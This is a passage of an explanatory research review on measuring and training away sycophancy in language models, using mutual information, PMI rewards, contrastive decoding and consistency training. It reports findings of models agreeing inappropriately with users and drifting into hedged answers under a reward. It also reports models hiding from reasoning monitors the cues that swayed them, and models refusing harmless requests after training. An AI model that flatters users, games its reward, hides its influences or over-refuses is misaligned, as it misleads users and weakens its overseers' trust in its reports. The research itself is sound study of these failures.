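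Suppose a question has two possible answers, and half of the users believe the right one. A model answers correctly 90% of the time when the user believes the right answer and 40% of the time when the user believes the wrong one, so it is right 65% of the time overall. The entropy of its answer is 0.93 bits if the user's opinion is unknown. If the opinion is known, the entropy is 0.47 bits for users who are right and 0.97 bits for users who are wrong, or 0.72 bits on average. The difference, I(Y;U|Q), is about 0.21 bits.

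The quantity measures how much the response depends on the user's opinion, not whether it agrees with that opinion or is accurate. A model scores zero if it always answers correctly or always answers wrongly. It scores the maximum of 1 bit if it always repeats the user's opinion or always contradicts it.

When the user is wrong, agreeing has a PMI of log(0.6/0.35), or 0.54, and the right answer has a PMI of log(0.4/0.65), or −0.49. The table shows how ideal training on this reward would change accuracy, calculated with the earlier formula for the best attainable model under a KL penalty of strength β.

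| | User is right | User is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| PMI reward, β = 1 | 98% | 19% | 59% |
| PMI reward, β = 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Real training may fall far short of this ideal, as it seems to with MIPO, but the direction is clear.

Recent tests of sycophancy make similar comparisons. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses the logarithm of a ratio: how often a model adopts a position when the user nudges it towards that position, divided by how often it does so when the user nudges it away. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the model in the example scores log(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, for the right answer. A model that contradicts its users gets a negative score, so this measure shows whether a model moves towards or away from the user's opinion, which mutual information does not.

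Whether a model agrees with both sides of a question depends heavily on the topic. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) had users take opposite positions and counted how often a model agreed with each. On whether cats or dogs are better, it agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. On evolution and the shape of the Earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. Some factual topics fell in between, such as a question about sugar, where it agreed with one side 90% of the time and the other 74%.

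### Profiles and past conversations

Many assistants now add a profile of the user, or earlier conversations, to the prompt. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, each from someone the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

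Each model answered without context, with a participant's whole conversation, and with a memory profile distilled from that conversation. The table shows the share of sycophantic responses without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when context was added.

| Model | No context | With conversation | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
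| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profiles had a large effect on three models and no clear effect on the other two, so knowing the user doesn't necessarily make a model agree more. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, which may account for part of the increase. The Llama figure for conversations is less certain than the others because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of conversations after which that model produced gibberish.

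Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers put unrelated machine-written conversations in the prompt, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

A second test used political explanations. Two models described a possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without a participant's conversation, and the participants rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The conversation made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But the ratings were higher when the model inferred the participant's politics more accurately. They rose by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini with each point on a five-point accuracy scale. This fits the mathematics, since a response can't reveal more about an opinion than its prompt does.

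Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test at Meta with 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw undeserved agreement from a model talking to a particular invented user. Each claim was labelled valid or invalid, so models were not penalised for agreeing with a user who was right. Their automated grader matched the majority of human judgements on 92% of 299 responses.

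They compared 13 conditions. A one-paragraph profile of the matching user, placed directly before the message, had the largest effect and raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose for all 14 models, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These are other conditions, again as changes from the same message without context:

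| Added context | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +7.0 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.4 |
| Long conversation with an invented user, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Long science, mathematics and coding conversation, no profile | −1.5 |

Another user's profile made little difference, and the user's tone mattered more than any profile. Without added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

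Both studies are relevant to the choice of contrast condition in training. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured users about 75% of the time, compared with 30% without. If the contrast is the same question with no context, reassurance has a PMI of log(0.75/0.30), or 0.92, and pointing out a fault has a PMI of log(0.25/0.70), or −1.03, so training would reward reassurance. Using another user's profile as the contrast would also reward inappropriate agreement, because in the Meta study the matching profile raised it and another user's profile barely did. That contrast would remove the incentive if every profile had the same effect. MIPO's personalisation training used both kinds of contrast.

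Neither study tested a model trained for mutual information, and published tests of sycophancy in such a model are hard to find. *InfoPO* (2025), which bases preference training on maximising mutual information, mainly addresses the balance between chat and reasoning ability. The argument that this training makes models more sycophantic therefore relies on the arithmetic and on how context affects ordinary models.

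### Subtracting the answer to a leading question

If dependence on the opinion is the problem, a developer can reverse the sign and penalise it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, did this during decoding, for models that answer questions about pictures. They added false hints to existing questions, such as "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." Their method has the model rewrite the question without the hint, then scores each token by

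(1 + α) × logit after the neutral question − α × logit after the leading question

This is guidance with the leading question as the negative prompt. The strength α increases with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, as in AdaCAD. A plausibility cut-off excludes unlikely tokens.

The table gives accuracy on the hardest part of POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in pictures, and on RealworldQA, a test of spatial understanding.

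| Model | POPE: neutral | POPE: leading | POPE: with method | RealworldQA: neutral | RealworldQA: leading | RealworldQA: with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 10.7 | 51.8 |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 47.7 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 54.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 79.9 | 55.7 | 32.2 | 42.8 |

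The method recovered the lost accuracy on POPE but only part of it on RealworldQA for most models. On RealworldQA, asking mPLUG-Owl2.1 to reason step by step worked better than the method, at 53.7%.

The subtraction may contribute little. At α = 0 the method just answers the neutral question, and four of the five models scored within a point of their neutral accuracy on POPE. Another step, meant to correct for emotional wording, has no effect as written because it multiplies every token's probability by the same number and then divides by the total, which cancels the change.

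A stronger subtraction can also make a sycophantic model contradict the user. In the earlier example, suppose the model answers the neutral question correctly 65% of the time. At α = 1, its accuracy rises to 84% when the user is wrong but falls to 28% when the user is right, because the method pushes the answer away from whatever the user believes. The average, 56%, is worse than the 65% it would get by ignoring the opinion. Zhao and colleagues made all of their hints false, so their tests could not show the drop in accuracy when the user is right.

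### Separating pressure from evidence

A user who disagrees may also give a good reason, and a model that ignored everything the user added would ignore the reason too. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the prompt into a question, evidence E and social pressure U, such as a claim to be an expert. Its aim is for the response Y to stay the same when only the pressure changes, and to change when the evidence is reversed. In terms of mutual information, the first condition is I(Y;U|Q,E) = 0 and the second requires I(Y;E|Q,U) > 0.

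They wrote two passages for each question that support opposite answers, and added pressure at three levels, always towards the answer that the first passage supports. The most informative case combines this pressure with the second passage, since the model must then resist the user and follow the evidence. The reward compares each response with the model's own response to the same passage without pressure. A separate model estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. The reward has five terms:

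- **Pressure resistance:** one minus the probability that the response contradicts the unpressured one.
- **Fidelity to the evidence:** the probability that the unpressured response implies this one.
- **Consistent position:** when the evidence opposes the user, the probability that the unpressured response implies this one minus the probability that it contradicts it.
- **Agreement penalty:** a deduction for hedging and for endorsing the opinion that the user is pressing.
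- **Correctness:** for mathematics and physics only.

The correctness term has the same formula as the evidence term, so adding it only increases the evidence term's weight. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, which works against the other terms.

Mohsin and colleagues trained models with GRPO, then tested them on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, a form of pressure that training had not included. Training lowered the sycophancy rate by 16 or 17 points in each of five models, from a range of 69% to 80% to a range of 53% to 64%. The models already rarely gave in when a user asked "Are you sure?", and training reduced how often they did by at most 4 points. Training did not help when the right response was to challenge the framing of a question or the user's moral view of a situation. The researchers explain that these cases require the model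 to question a premise rather than resist a claim of authority.

In an early version of the training, the model drifted into short, hedged responses, averaging fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. Hedging is an easy way to keep pressure from affecting a response, so rewarding independence from the user can bring back the generic answers that a PMI reward is meant to remove. The researchers prevented this by first fine-tuning on unpressured responses and by using a stronger KL penalty.

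### Training for consistency

Consistency training removes the need for a separate reward. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers a plain question, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response when the user has suggested a wrong answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't use a response. It trains the model so that its internal states match as it reads the end of the prompt with and without the suggestion.

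They also tried DPO with the plain response as the chosen one and the response to the biased prompt as the rejected one. This is MIPO in reverse, because it prefers the response written without the user's suggestion. By the same derivation, the ideal reward is log p_ref(y|Q) − log p_ref(y|Q,U), and the best attainable model is

p*(y|Q,U) ∝ p_ref(y|Q)^(1/β) × p_ref(y|Q,U)^(1−1/β)

At β = 1, this is the model's answer to the plain question. With a smaller β, it subtracts the biased prediction, as Zhao and colleagues do with α = 1/β − 1, and can overshoot in the same way. BCT doesn't overshoot this way because its target is the plain response.

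Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with no suggestion in the prompt.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Reversed DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 |
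| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 |

BCT and ACT made every model less sycophantic. They cost little accuracy, except when ACT was used on the smallest Gemma and on Gemini. The improvement was at most 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the least sycophantic. The reversed DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. Overshooting can't explain that increase, since it would push the model away from the wrong suggestions.

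The plain responses have to come from the model being trained. When the researchers used responses from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. They also applied BCT to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. It stopped most of them, but Gemini then answered only 73% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, down from 98%.

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the user's cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems and the model confirmed them. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and increased it in 18 of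 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the DeepMind results to their starting models, whose responses to plain prompts often already contained the fault.

Another side effect of BCT is that it can make models less likely to mention what influenced their answers. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked at cases where a cue, such as an argument for a wrong option, had changed a model's answer. In these cases, the two models tested mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. BCT trains the model to reproduce a response written without the cue, which therefore never mentions it. Someone who reads the model's reasoning to check for undue influence would then be less likely to find it.

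Their alternative compares only how often the model picks the suggested answer. Suppose it does so in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without. Each response with the cue earns

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Following the cue therefore earns −0.21 and not following it earns 0.14, whatever the rest of the response contains. On kinds of cue that training had not included, this reduced sycophancy as much as BCT for Llama 3.1 8B and more for GPT OSS 20B, without making either model mention the cues significantly less. On the kind it had trained on, GPT OSS did mention the cue less. The method needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each.

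### Which facts about a user should change the answer

Avoiding sycophancy is compatible with personalisation. Suppose two people ask whether they can drink grapefruit juice with their cholesterol medicine. One takes simvastatin, which interacts with the juice, and the other takes pravastatin, which doesn't. They need different answers, and a pharmacist needs a different explanation from a patient. But a user's belief that the warning is a myth shouldn't change the answer.

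Call the user's knowledge and needs N and their opinion O. The information in a personalised response then splits again:

I(Y;N,O|Q) = I(Y;N|Q) + I(Y;O|Q,N)

A developer could reward the first part and penalise the second. They could estimate the second by writing pairs of profiles that differ only in the opinion and comparing the factual claims in the responses. None of the studies above trained a model on both parts together.

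Real profiles are harder to divide this way. Jain and colleagues found that GPT 4.1 Mini could infer the politics of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately from their conversations, so deleting the opinions users state would not remove every sign of their views. What should affect the response also depends on the question. A user's taste in films should change a film recommendation, and the side a user has to argue should change a debate speech.

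A user's opinion can be evidence. If users in the earlier example were right 80% of the time instead of half, the sycophantic model would be right 80% of the time, and the model that ignored them only 65%. The sycophantic model would still be the worse source of a second opinion, since it would correct only 40% of mistaken users, while the independent model would correct 65%. *BASIL* (2025) accounts for the evidence in an opinion by comparing the effect of a user's belief with the effect of a third party's. Suppose a model's confidence in an answer falls from 65% to 55% when a third party disagrees, and to 40% when the user does. The first 10 points could be a reasonable response to evidence, and the other 15 look like deference. This assumes that the user and the third party are equally likely to be right, which fails if the user is a doctor asking about a drug.

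*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. Mutual information can help detect the first two, but the third requires judging what the right response would have been.

Human raters disagree about whether the more validating response is better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences and subtracted how often people preferred the less validating response from how often they preferred the more validating one. The overall margins were small, between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points. But where users had made invalid moral claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the response they like, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in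 five countries to study differences in values. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could therefore learn to reward validating such claims, while one trained on Community Alignment could learn a slight preference against it.

Using a model to judge responses introduces its own bias. The same researchers had Claude Opus write grading instructions for desirable values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model on each. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. With 20 values picked at random, favouring the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases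 and reduced it in others.

A training signal can enforce a distinction that someone has already made between prompt content that should affect the response and content that shouldn't. In consistency training, a developer makes this distinction by choosing which cues to add to the plain question. In Mohsin and colleagues' reward, the developer makes it by labelling one passage as evidence and another as pressure. PMI uses no such labels, so it can't make the distinction by itself.
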